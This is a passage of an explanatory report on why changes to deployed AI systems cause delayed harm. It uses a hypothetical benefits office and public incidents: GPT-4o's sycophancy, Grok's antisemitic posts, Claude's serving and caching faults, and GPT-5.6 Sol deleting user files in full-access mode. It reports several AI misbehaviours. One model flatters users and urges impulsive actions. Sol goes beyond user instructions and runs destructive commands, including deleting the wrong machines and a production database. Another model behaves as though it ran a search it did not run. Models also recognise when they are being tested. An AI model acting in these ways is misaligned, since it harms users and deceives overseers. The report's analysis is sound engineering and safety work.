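# Delayed and unintended effects of changing an AI system in production

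## What counts as a change to an AI system in use, and why can harm appear late?

Organisations keep changing their AI systems after launch. They swap in a newer model, reword its instructions, adjust a cut-off score, connect another database or give staff a different checking procedure. Each of these is a production change, which means any change to an AI system in real use or to the human work around it. Operators make such changes to fix faults, cut costs or speed things up, and they usually test them first. Some changes pass the tests but still cause harm, which can take weeks or months to notice.

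A hypothetical benefits office receives 40,000 claims a month. An AI system scores each claim between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be in order. Claims that score above 0.8 go to a fast track, where a caseworker approves them after a brief check, and the rest go to full review. Even this simple process has at least eight parts that someone can change.

| Part | In the benefits office | An example of a production change |
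|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, learned from past cases, that turn a claim into a score | The supplier releases a newer model |
| Written instructions | The standing text that accompanies every claim and sets out the task | A manager adds a line asking for shorter summaries |
| Default settings | How much computation the model spends on a claim | Engineers lower it from high to medium to save time |
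| Decision threshold | The score above which a claim goes to the fast track | The office lowers it from 0.8 to 0.75 |
| Data sources | Outside records, such as an income register | The tax authority records self-employed income differently |
| Tools | Software the model can operate | The model gains the power to send letters asking for missing documents |
| Serving software | The programs that carry claims to the model and results back | Engineers spread the traffic over different servers |
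| Human procedure | What caseworkers check, and how long they have | The fast-track check shrinks from ten minutes to four |

The income register is a particular problem because the tax authority can change it without anyone at the benefits office knowing. But people also overlook parts inside their own organisation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a decline in the company's coding product to a default setting, a caching change and a line of instructions. The layer that runs the model was unaffected. Serving software had caused problems at the same company a few months earlier. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a fault sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers on 5 August 2025. After a routine change to how traffic was spread over servers, the figure reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

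### Why one part disturbs the others

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by Google engineers, is the classic account of this problem, which it summarizes as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The mechanism it describes is still useful to understand, although the paper dates from the era of prediction systems for tasks such as choosing advertisements and filtering spam, and it reports engineering experience, with no measurements of how often things go wrong.

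A model learns all its weights together. Suppose the sorter uses income, rent and household size. Income and rent carry overlapping information, so training splits the weight between them in whichever way best fits past cases. If the tax authority then redefines income and the office retrains the model, the weights on rent and household size change too. If the office does not retrain it, the model applies the old weights to income figures calculated under the new definition. In ordinary software, an engineer can isolate a component by specifying exactly what it must return. This is harder with machine learning because, as Sculley and colleagues point out, people use it precisely where they cannot specify the desired behaviour without relying on data.

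Parts of a system also come to depend on one another's faults. If an input has always been slightly wrong, the model has learned to compensate, and correcting the input without notice will make its results less accurate. Thresholds also depend on the model they were set for. Someone at the office chose 0.8 by studying the old model's scores. A new model might rank claims better but give higher scores overall, so that 60% of claims clear the threshold instead of 50%. That would put 4,000 extra claims a month on the fast track, although nobody decided to relax the checks. Anthropic found a similar problem in its serving software. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding a deeper fault, which surfaced in August 2025 when engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause.

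Some users of the output are unregistered, and Sculley and colleagues call them undeclared consumers. If a fraud team reads the sorter's scores from a log file, for example, a change to the sorter is also a change to fraud detection.

"Everything" is an exaggeration, since many changes barely affect the other parts. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses a narrower notion of entanglement, in which components are so connected that modifying one requires changing others. The old slogan may fit better for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act over several steps. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) notes that agents' outputs can guide tool calls, write to memory and trigger actions in outside systems. Once the benefits sorter can send letters, a reworded instruction affects which letters go out, and therefore which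 documents come back for the next round of scoring.

### The usual path to release

Large developers test a new version in several ways. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT: tests on fixed datasets, hands-on trials by experts, safety checks, a small live experiment and finally the rollout. The benefits office could use much the same process.

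It would begin with an offline evaluation, a test on a fixed set of cases before release and without real users. The office runs both versions on 1,000 old claims whose correct outcome it knows. Because the claims are identical, any difference in the results comes from the versions, or from chance if the model's answers vary from run to run. The test cannot reveal a fault on a kind of claim that the set lacks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, list two further weaknesses of the usual safety tests for language models. Testers often pick prompts because they are difficult or likely to provoke failure, so the results are a poor guide to how often failures will happen in ordinary use. Models can also sometimes infer that they are in a test. When the researchers, who work at OpenAI, asked a model to sort transcripts, it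 labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. This does not show that models behave differently when they recognise a test, but it is a reason to be wary of a clean result.

In an expert trial, experienced caseworkers use the new version for a few days. They can notice things nobody thought to measure, such as an accurate summary that leaves out the one detail a reviewer needs. But they see few cases, and their unease is easy to overrule. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update after some of its expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off. It began withdrawing the update within days.

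An A/B test randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the version, so this test provides the best evidence of cause of any step on the path. But it covers only what the office measures while the test runs. After two weeks, the office will have good figures on processing time and on how often caseworkers override the sorter, but almost no appeal decisions.

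The staged rollout comes last. The new version goes to a growing share of users, perhaps 1%, then 10%, then half, then everyone, with a check at each step. This limits how many people a fast-acting fault can hurt, and it can expose problems that arise only under heavy traffic. If the stages are short, a slow-acting fault passes through all of them. Anthropic also releases to small groups first, but neither that precaution nor its evaluations and spot checks caught the server faults of 2025, partly because the model often recovered well from isolated mistakes. Once the rollout reaches 100%, the office also has no one left on the old version to compare with.

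### Five reasons for delay

Averages can hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose the old sorter routes 900 of the 1,000 test claims correctly and the new one routes 920. The new sorter might have fixed 20 claims and broken none, or fixed 80 and misrouted 60 that the old one got right (engineers call each of the 60 a negative flip). If most of those 60 claims come from seasonal workers, the office has made life harder for them while reporting an improvement. The harm is worse when errors fall repeatedly on the same people. In Anthropic's server fault, a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people were affected far more often than the overall rate of 16%.

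Rare failures need many uses before they appear at all. If a failure strikes each claim independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* claims is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a failure affects one claim in 10,000, a test on 1,000 claims has about a 10% chance of showing it. A month of real work, at 40,000 claims, has a 98% chance, and the failure will affect four people on average. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a much wider gap for language models, with hundreds to thousands of queries in a typical test set and billions a day in use. For every test query, they measure how likely the model is to produce the bad output, even if the one answer a tester saw was fine. They then fit a curve to the ten riskiest queries and extend it to larger volumes. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse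 risk across 90,000, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. The method is useful, but it assumes that real queries resemble the test queries, and its forecasts are sensitive to which queries were in the test. Williams and colleagues note that even a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

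For many systems, the true outcome arrives long after the decision. At the annual review, the office learns that it wrongly paid a claim. It learns that it wrongly refused one when the claimant wins an appeal, and if the claimant gives up, it never learns. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites research that describes true outcomes after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Until they arrive, the office has to rely on substitutes such as speed, complaints and overrides, and a change can improve all of these while making decisions worse. By the time the appeals against March's decisions are settled in August, the office may also have made three more changes, any of which could be blamed for the later errors.

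People take time to adapt to a changed system. In the first week caseworkers may read the new summaries closely, but after three months of good summaries they may skim. Claimants' advisers learn which wording gets a claim onto the fast track. A two-week test measures people while they still have their old habits. This mechanism is plausible, but the monitoring literature contains little evidence of how large the effect is. The NIST publication records a workshop participant asking how to document changes in users' behaviour, and it lists feedback between people and AI systems as a subject with too little research. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns of a conversation instead of one, and in preliminary experiments saw no meaningful improvement in their predictions. That is mildly reassuring about adaptation within a single chat, but it doesn't show how caseworkers' habits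 change over months of use.

Finally, a system's outputs can enter the data that people later use to judge or retrain it, which creates a feedback loop. The benefits office checks fast-track claims only briefly, so it records few of their errors, while it catches and records more in the claims it reviews fully. A model retrained on those records will learn to treat the claims the previous model fast-tracked as nearly always sound. Sculley and colleagues call this a direct loop, and distinguish it from a hidden loop, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world. They add that loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when an organisation seldom updates its model. This could happen at the benefits office, which retrains its model once a year.

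### Telling a change from drift

When harm appears late, it can be hard to tell whether a change to the system caused it, because other conditions also change while the office waits for results. Drift is a change in performance over time that happens because the world or the users change, even if the system does not. Suppose the sorter made errors on 6% of claims in September, the office installed a new model on 1 October, and the October error rate was 8%. The new model may have caused the increase, but so may a new housing supplement that opened in October and brought in many unfamiliar forms.

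What the office needs to know is how the old version would have done on the October claims. If its error rate would have been 9%, the sum works out as follows:

- effect of the change: 8% − 9% = −1 percentage point
- drift: 9% − 6% = +3 percentage points

The new model helped, but a before-and-after comparison would have made it look harmful. If the old version had stayed at 6% on the October claims, the new model would have caused the entire two-point rise. Comparing the two versions on the same cases over the same period distinguishes these possibilities.

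The behaviour of an AI system in use can vary enough to matter even without a change of model. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive model releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked how often various kinds of misbehaviour occurred. The median variation within the life of one model was larger than the median variation from one model to the next, but the largest shifts occurred between models. The researchers caution that OpenAI updated the system's standing instructions and made other adjustments during this period, so some of the apparent drift was probably due to these changes, which the comparison did not separate out.

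Their own method compares the old and new models on the same cases. They take real conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. When a misbehaviour's real frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts covering the same categories. The frequencies themselves were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It greatly underestimated how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attributed most of that error to differences between their test set-up and the live one. Using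 identical cases is therefore not enough if the tools, settings or serving software differ.

Replaying old cases cannot show how caseworkers and claimants would have behaved after three months with the new sorter, because the people in September's files were responding to the old one. Better engineering will not remove this limit. To find out, the office has to run both versions side by side on randomly divided claims until the appeals come in. Even then, a caseworker who handles claims from both versions will carry habits from one to the other, which can distort the comparison, so it may be wiser to divide the caseworkers as well as the claims.

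## What happened when changes that had passed their tests went wrong?

Between April 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each had to explain publicly why a production change had made a widely used AI product worse. In four of the five cases below, the developer found a cause and removed it. In the fifth, a new model deleted people's files. Users reported the losses before anyone knew the cause, and OpenAI's later explanation does not cover all of them.

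### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI combined several changes to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, into a single update. It wanted the model to make better use of user feedback, stored memories about each user and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have.

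The sycophancy probably came from training, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

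Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as in this invented example. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
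| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Moving 0.1 of the reward weight to users' thumbs ratings still leaves the frank answer scoring higher than the flattering one, and so does moving 0.2. But if both changes are made, training starts to favour flattery.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the new version. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its guidelines for model behavior discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The expert testers were uneasy mainly about tone and style, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. That approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update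 had trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A model that had learned to get approval was bound to do well in the test.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday 28 April they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted roughly five days. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people had received harmful advice or acted on it.

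It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to announce small updates, having not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

### Grok, July 2025

Grok is a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, its developer, xAI, updated code that feeds into it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the update unexpectedly brought a set of discontinued instructions back into use. The quoted passages don't give the update's purpose or mention any tests, so it is unclear whether the change had passed any.

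Within hours Grok was posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it observed the problem on the morning of 8 July. Its engineers then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and identified three lines. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

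An instruction to match a post's tone does little harm when the post is about football, but following it under an extremist post means writing more extremism. Tests on ordinary posts might therefore have shown nothing unusual. This explanation is plausible but perhaps incomplete, because Engadget also reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting.

The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and began publishing Grok's current instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

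### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's server fault is the clearest case of a later change making an earlier fault worse. From 5 August 2025, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for very long inputs. A routine traffic change on 29 August sent many more of them there. If the company had reviewed only that day's change, it would have found nothing unusual, because the fault predated it.

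A fault that affects a small share of requests can still reach many users. Anthropic found that about 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. At the initial rate of 0.8% per request, a user who sends 50 independent requests has a 33% chance of encountering the fault at least once. The real requests were not independent, so the errors were more clustered than this calculation assumes.

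Two more faults appeared while this one was growing. On 25 August, a wrong setting began to corrupt some answers, so a question asked in English could get a reply containing Thai or Chinese characters. The other fault appeared when a rewrite of the code that selects each next word, meant to make the selection more precise, exposed the compiler fault that the old workaround had hidden. Anthropic confirmed that the compiler fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5. It could never reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too.

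Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's checks detected it. They began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. Complaints jumped on 29 August, yet engineers did not immediately connect them to the traffic change made that day. The symptoms also differed between platforms. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so most customers there had nothing to report. Privacy rules further slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

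Anthropic began deploying a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, and it reached all of the company's own service by 16 September. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the matter as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems serving customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters and planned better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

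### Claude Code, March and April 2026

About six months later, complaints were growing again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant that reads, writes and runs software for programmers. Anthropic eventually traced them to three changes made for different reasons.

The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and slightly less capable, so Anthropic knew about the loss but misjudged how much users would mind. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the medium default even after Anthropic added notices and made the control easier to find. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and called it the wrong trade-off.

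The second change, on 26 March, was meant to reduce the processing needed to resume long conversations. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made previous edits. It also stores text that the system has already processed in a temporary cache. After a long pause, the cache drops this text and the system must process the conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) includes an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, a conversation of 900,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Resuming it after an hour would use up a significant part of the customer's allowance.

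Engineers therefore decided to have the software delete a session's old reasoning once, after the session had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn as well. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also kept the cache from working, so a change meant to save computation probably increased it. Anthropic believes the cache problem is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

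The bug had got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company described idle sessions as a corner case, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read its account, and he estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in recent ones.

Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder to find. One, on message queuing, ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, so staff used a slightly different system from customers. The other changed how the model's reasoning appeared on screen and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers could miss it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

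Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew where the bug was, and they did not report how many false alarms the newer model would raise on code without bugs.

The third change came on 16 April, together with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. A new instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines of the instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The engineers withdrew the limit on 20 April.

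Laid out by date, the changes overlapped less than the complaints suggested.

| Period in 2026 | Change in force | Users exposed to it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 26 March | Lower default effort | Those who kept the default |
| 26 March to 7 April | Lower default effort and the caching bug | Those who kept the default, and those who returned to idle sessions |
| 7 to 10 April | Caching bug | Those who returned to idle sessions |
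| 10 to 16 April | None of the three | None |
| 16 to 20 April | Word limit | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

A programmer who always chose high effort and worked in short sessions would have noticed nothing until 16 April, and might then have blamed the new model released that day. A colleague who kept the default and left sessions open overnight would have seen quality decline, then decline more steeply, recover in two steps and decline again. Pooling reports like these obscured the separate starting dates, so Anthropic saw only that quality seemed generally worse and less consistent. As in 2025, the company at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems.

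Some outside evidence supports the users. Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her findings make it hard to dismiss the complaints as imagination, but they do not show how much each of the three changes contributed, and Anthropic's account does not verify everything she claimed. Other criticisms are harder to assess. A commenter on the forum Hacker News suspected that Anthropic had pruned idle sessions to save money and used speed as an excuse. A Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still present after the reversal. The phrases that user quoted differ from the word limits Anthropic had removed, so the user and Anthropic may both be correct.

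Anthropic said it would test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model with a broad set of evaluations, and would use longer observation and gradual release for changes that might reduce quality. It also said more of its staff would use exactly the version customers have. OpenAI had done much the same while investigating complaints about Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes moving all internal use to the set-up that served outside customers.

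### GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the safety tests it had run on the new family of three models. Programmers can use Sol, the most capable of the three, through Codex. Codex normally runs the model's commands in a sandbox, a closed-off area where they cannot damage the rest of the computer, but users can remove that protection by choosing full-access mode.

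OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test for this kind of accident. The model has to finish a task without overwriting changes and data that testers have placed in its way. OpenAI had previously tested and released its models with extra instructions to be careful. For GPT-5.6, it dropped those instructions and trained the model to be careful instead, partly so that it could work more autonomously. GPT-5.6 Sol matched its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on a measure that combined finishing the task with avoiding overwrites, but scored slightly lower on avoiding overwrites alone.

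Other tests had shown that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks, although the absolute rates remained low. The Indian Express (2026) recounts one of OpenAI's examples, in which a user told Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them and deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead.

Within days, users reported losing files and data. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, said Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database, the live data behind a working service. Another developer, Joey Kudish, lost files but had copies of them. At that point the cause was unknown. The Indian Express cautioned that there was no statistically reliable evidence to blame the model, and on 15 July Ticong (2026) wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* that nobody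 had confirmed a single flaw.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave an explanation the next day, which Willison reproduced. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode, without the sandbox or an automatic review of risky actions. The model would try to change $HOME, which holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder. It would then delete the personal folder by mistake. Sottiaux did not give the exact commands, but if $HOME still pointed to the personal folder, an ordinary command to clean up the temporary folder would erase the user's files.

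This accounts well for a loss like Shumer's, but not for what happened to Lemos. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Lemos's database disappeared after Sol decided unprompted to run "destructive integration tests". Vaughan also observes that every reported deletion occurred in full-access mode with no sandbox. The permissions therefore seem to have been necessary in the known cases, but they don't explain why the model took such actions once it had them.

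The new model, GPT-5.6, may not have been the decisive change either, since similar accidents happened before it and with another company's model. In March 2026, a user reported in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that GPT-5.4, also with full access, had deleted files across several folders and the desktop. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar loss with an Anthropic model, in which a test script reused a variable name in its clean-up step shortly after Anthropic's software had automatically switched the developer to an older model.

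GPT-5.6 could still have made deletions more frequent. The system card's finding about exceeding users' intentions suggests it may have, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports OpenAI as saying that instructions to be especially persistent make the behaviour worse. Removing the cautious instructions may also have contributed, but OpenAI hasn't said that it did, and the overwriting test gives the idea little support. To settle the question, someone would have to run GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the same tasks with the same permissions and count the deletions. OpenAI has since made a roughly similar comparison for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. That suggests improvement since July, though the flags cover much more than deleted files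 and the result doesn't show whether Sol was worse than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI said that deletions happened "extremely rarely", without giving a rate. In July it promised new instructions for the model, more guidance towards the safer modes, further safeguards in the software around the model and a detailed post-mortem. Accounts of what it did next are second-hand. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), relaying The Decoder on 20 August, reports that Codex now checks the target of every deletion command and that users can no longer enter full-access mode by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told the model not to reuse settings such as $HOME for temporary files and gave it more safety training. Both articles attribute the problem to the clean-up of temporary folders, and neither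 explains the lost database.

### What the cases have in common

Missing tests were only part of the problem. OpenAI measured whether users approved of GPT-4o's answers, but it needed to measure whether the answers deserved approval. Anthropic tested the caching change thoroughly, but under conditions in which the bug rarely appeared. For the effort setting and GPT-5.6, tests detected a drawback or a risk, and the company judged it small enough to accept. More testing would have prevented those two decisions only if it had shown how much the problem would matter to users.

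Conspicuous faults seem to have ended sooner than subtle ones. A chatbot praising Hitler was offline in 16 hours, and the flattering GPT-4o was gone in about five days. The caching bug lasted 15 days, the fault in Anthropic's routing lasted 30 days before the first fix, and the lower effort setting lasted 34. These last three made a product somewhat worse for some users some of the time, which looks much like the ordinary variation in a language model's output. The word limit lasted only four days, but Anthropic was already investigating when it introduced the limit.

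Much of the detection relied on users' reports, which limits how far the pattern applies to other systems. All five products have large numbers of users, many of whom are technically skilled and complain in public. By contrast, a person whose benefit claim goes to the wrong queue has no earlier version to compare it with and may never learn that an AI system was involved. Every fault here also came to light within weeks, so these accounts don't include harms that take many months to emerge or that nobody connects with a change.

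These accounts come largely from the companies responsible, which chose what to publish and had reputations to protect. In both of its reports, for example, Anthropic denies that it ever deliberately reduces the quality of its models, a claim outsiders cannot check directly. The technical explanations are more convincing where engineers removed a suspected cause and saw the behaviour change, as xAI says it did with Grok's instructions, than where they inferred the cause from the outcome, as OpenAI did in its early assessment of GPT-4o. None of the companies reported how many other changes it made without trouble over the same period, so the cases cannot show how often a change that passes its tests later causes harm.

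## How can a system that is better on average make new mistakes?

A new version of the claim sorter at the benefits office could be better on average and still misroute claims that the old version handled correctly. Researchers call these errors negative flips and measure how common they are with the negative flip rate.

Suppose a developer runs both versions on the same 1,000 cases. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 840.

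| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The gain of 4 percentage points is the net result of 100 repaired cases and 60 newly broken ones. Churn, the share of cases whose result changes in either direction, is 16%. You can't calculate churn from the two scores alone, because they are compatible with any number of negative flips from 0 to 160.

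Researchers use the same name for two ways of calculating this rate. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) divides by all cases, which here gives 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the old version got right, which gives 60 ÷ 800, or 7.5%. The two figures differ more when the old version is less accurate. In one of Sheng and Lu's tests, the old model answered 1,245 of 3,000 questions correctly and the new one got 365 of those wrong, which is 29.3% by their method and 12.2% by the other.

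Ricci and colleagues also report a relative rate, which makes it easier to compare updates with different accuracy:

relative rate = negative flip rate ÷ (old accuracy × new error rate).

In the example this is 0.06 ÷ (0.80 × 0.16), or about 47%. The product in brackets is the flip rate to expect if the new version's errors were unrelated to the old version's. The actual flip rate was less than half of that.

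### Where the new errors come from

Ordinary training rewards a model for getting cases right, with no extra reward for those its predecessor got right. The clearest explanation of how this leads to new mistakes comes from image classifiers. A classifier scores every category and picks the highest. The margin is the gap between the correct category's score and the highest score among the others. When developers add categories, margins tend to shrink, and images that were barely classified correctly can become misclassified. In a small demonstration by Ricci and colleagues, a classifier that already recognised cats became worse at separating them from neighbouring categories after it also learned dogs.

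With language models, a change in default behaviour can have a similar effect, because a developer may rely on the old model doing things that are not in the instructions. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested how updates to GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 affected many requirements under different instructions. Performance fell in 22.9% of cases. It fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements that the instructions left out, almost twice the share for stated requirements. A team might not think to ask for text that readers can skim, for example, but a minor GPT-4o update in 2024 made the model 48% less likely to produce it.

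### Separating real change from luck

A language model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of a difference between two versions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) accounted for this by asking each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. There were 500 questions each in physics, law, psychology and economics. The study compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3.

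To decide which questions had really changed, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where it shows whether a patient's score has moved by more than the measurement error of the test. If *p* is the share of the ten runs that were correct, then for each question:

RCI = (*p*<sub>new</sub> − *p*<sub>old</sub>) ÷ *S*<sub>diff</sub>

*S*<sub>diff</sub> = √(SEM<sub>old</sub>² + SEM<sub>new</sub>²)

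SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*)

SEM is the standard error of measurement for one model, and SD is the spread of *p* across all the questions. The reliability, *r*, measures how well the results from five of the runs agree with those from the other five, with a correction for splitting the runs in half. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. For the Qwen pair, *S*<sub>diff</sub> was 0.055. A question that went from five correct runs to six has an index of 0.1 ÷ 0.055, or 1.8, and counts as unchanged. One that went from two to nine has an index of 12.7 and counts as a reliable improvement.

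Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher on average than Qwen 2.5. It did better on 306 questions and worse on 254. For half of these questions, the number of correct answers in ten runs changed by at least nine. The losses were also concentrated in certain subjects. Qwen 3 did better overall in physics, psychology and economics, but in law it improved on only four questions for every five on which it got worse. A law firm that upgraded because of the higher average would have had a worse model for its own work. In the Llama pair, physics was the subject that got worse.

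The Llama results are less dependable because the counts of changed questions are inconsistent. Some passages imply 426, while others give 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, a total of 591. Cacioli also reports that 56.4% of the 952 Llama questions with room to change moved by at least two runs in ten. That makes 537 questions, which should all count as reliable changes by the stated cut-off, but 537 matches neither of the other totals.

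Cacioli also ran a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the version labels at random and counts the resulting changes. For Qwen, 95% of the random trials had no more than 299 deteriorations. The actual count was 254, so Cacioli concludes that random labelling could have produced it. However, the test probably shows only whether improvements outnumber deteriorations by more than chance would allow, not whether the deteriorations are real. It appears to have swapped each question's ten answers as a block, so a changed question stayed changed and only its direction was random. Tossing a coin for the direction of each of the 560 changed questions would give almost exactly the same limit of 299. The Llama limit of 229 fits a total of 426 changed questions in the same way, and with that total (about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations) neither count exceeds the limit.

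The index also applies one estimate of noise to every question, and that estimate is small because most questions were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their counts of correct answers over ten runs will differ by at least two about half the time, and each such difference would be classed as reliable. Cacioli calls the main analysis cautious because separate estimates for easy and hard questions found even more change, but for questions of middling difficulty, the single estimate lets too much noise count as change. Noise is still a poor explanation for most of the Qwen changes. About 84% of them were shifts of at least four runs in ten, which would occur only about 12% of the time for a question with unchanged 50% odds.

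Asking each question only once is even worse. When Cacioli ran the Llama pair once with the randomness turned off, 329 questions seemed to have changed, but 83 of them (25%) had not reliably changed. The single run also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. In the abstract, Cacioli describes the 25% as a share of unchanged questions, but it is a share of the questions the single run flagged.

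### Evidence from commercial models

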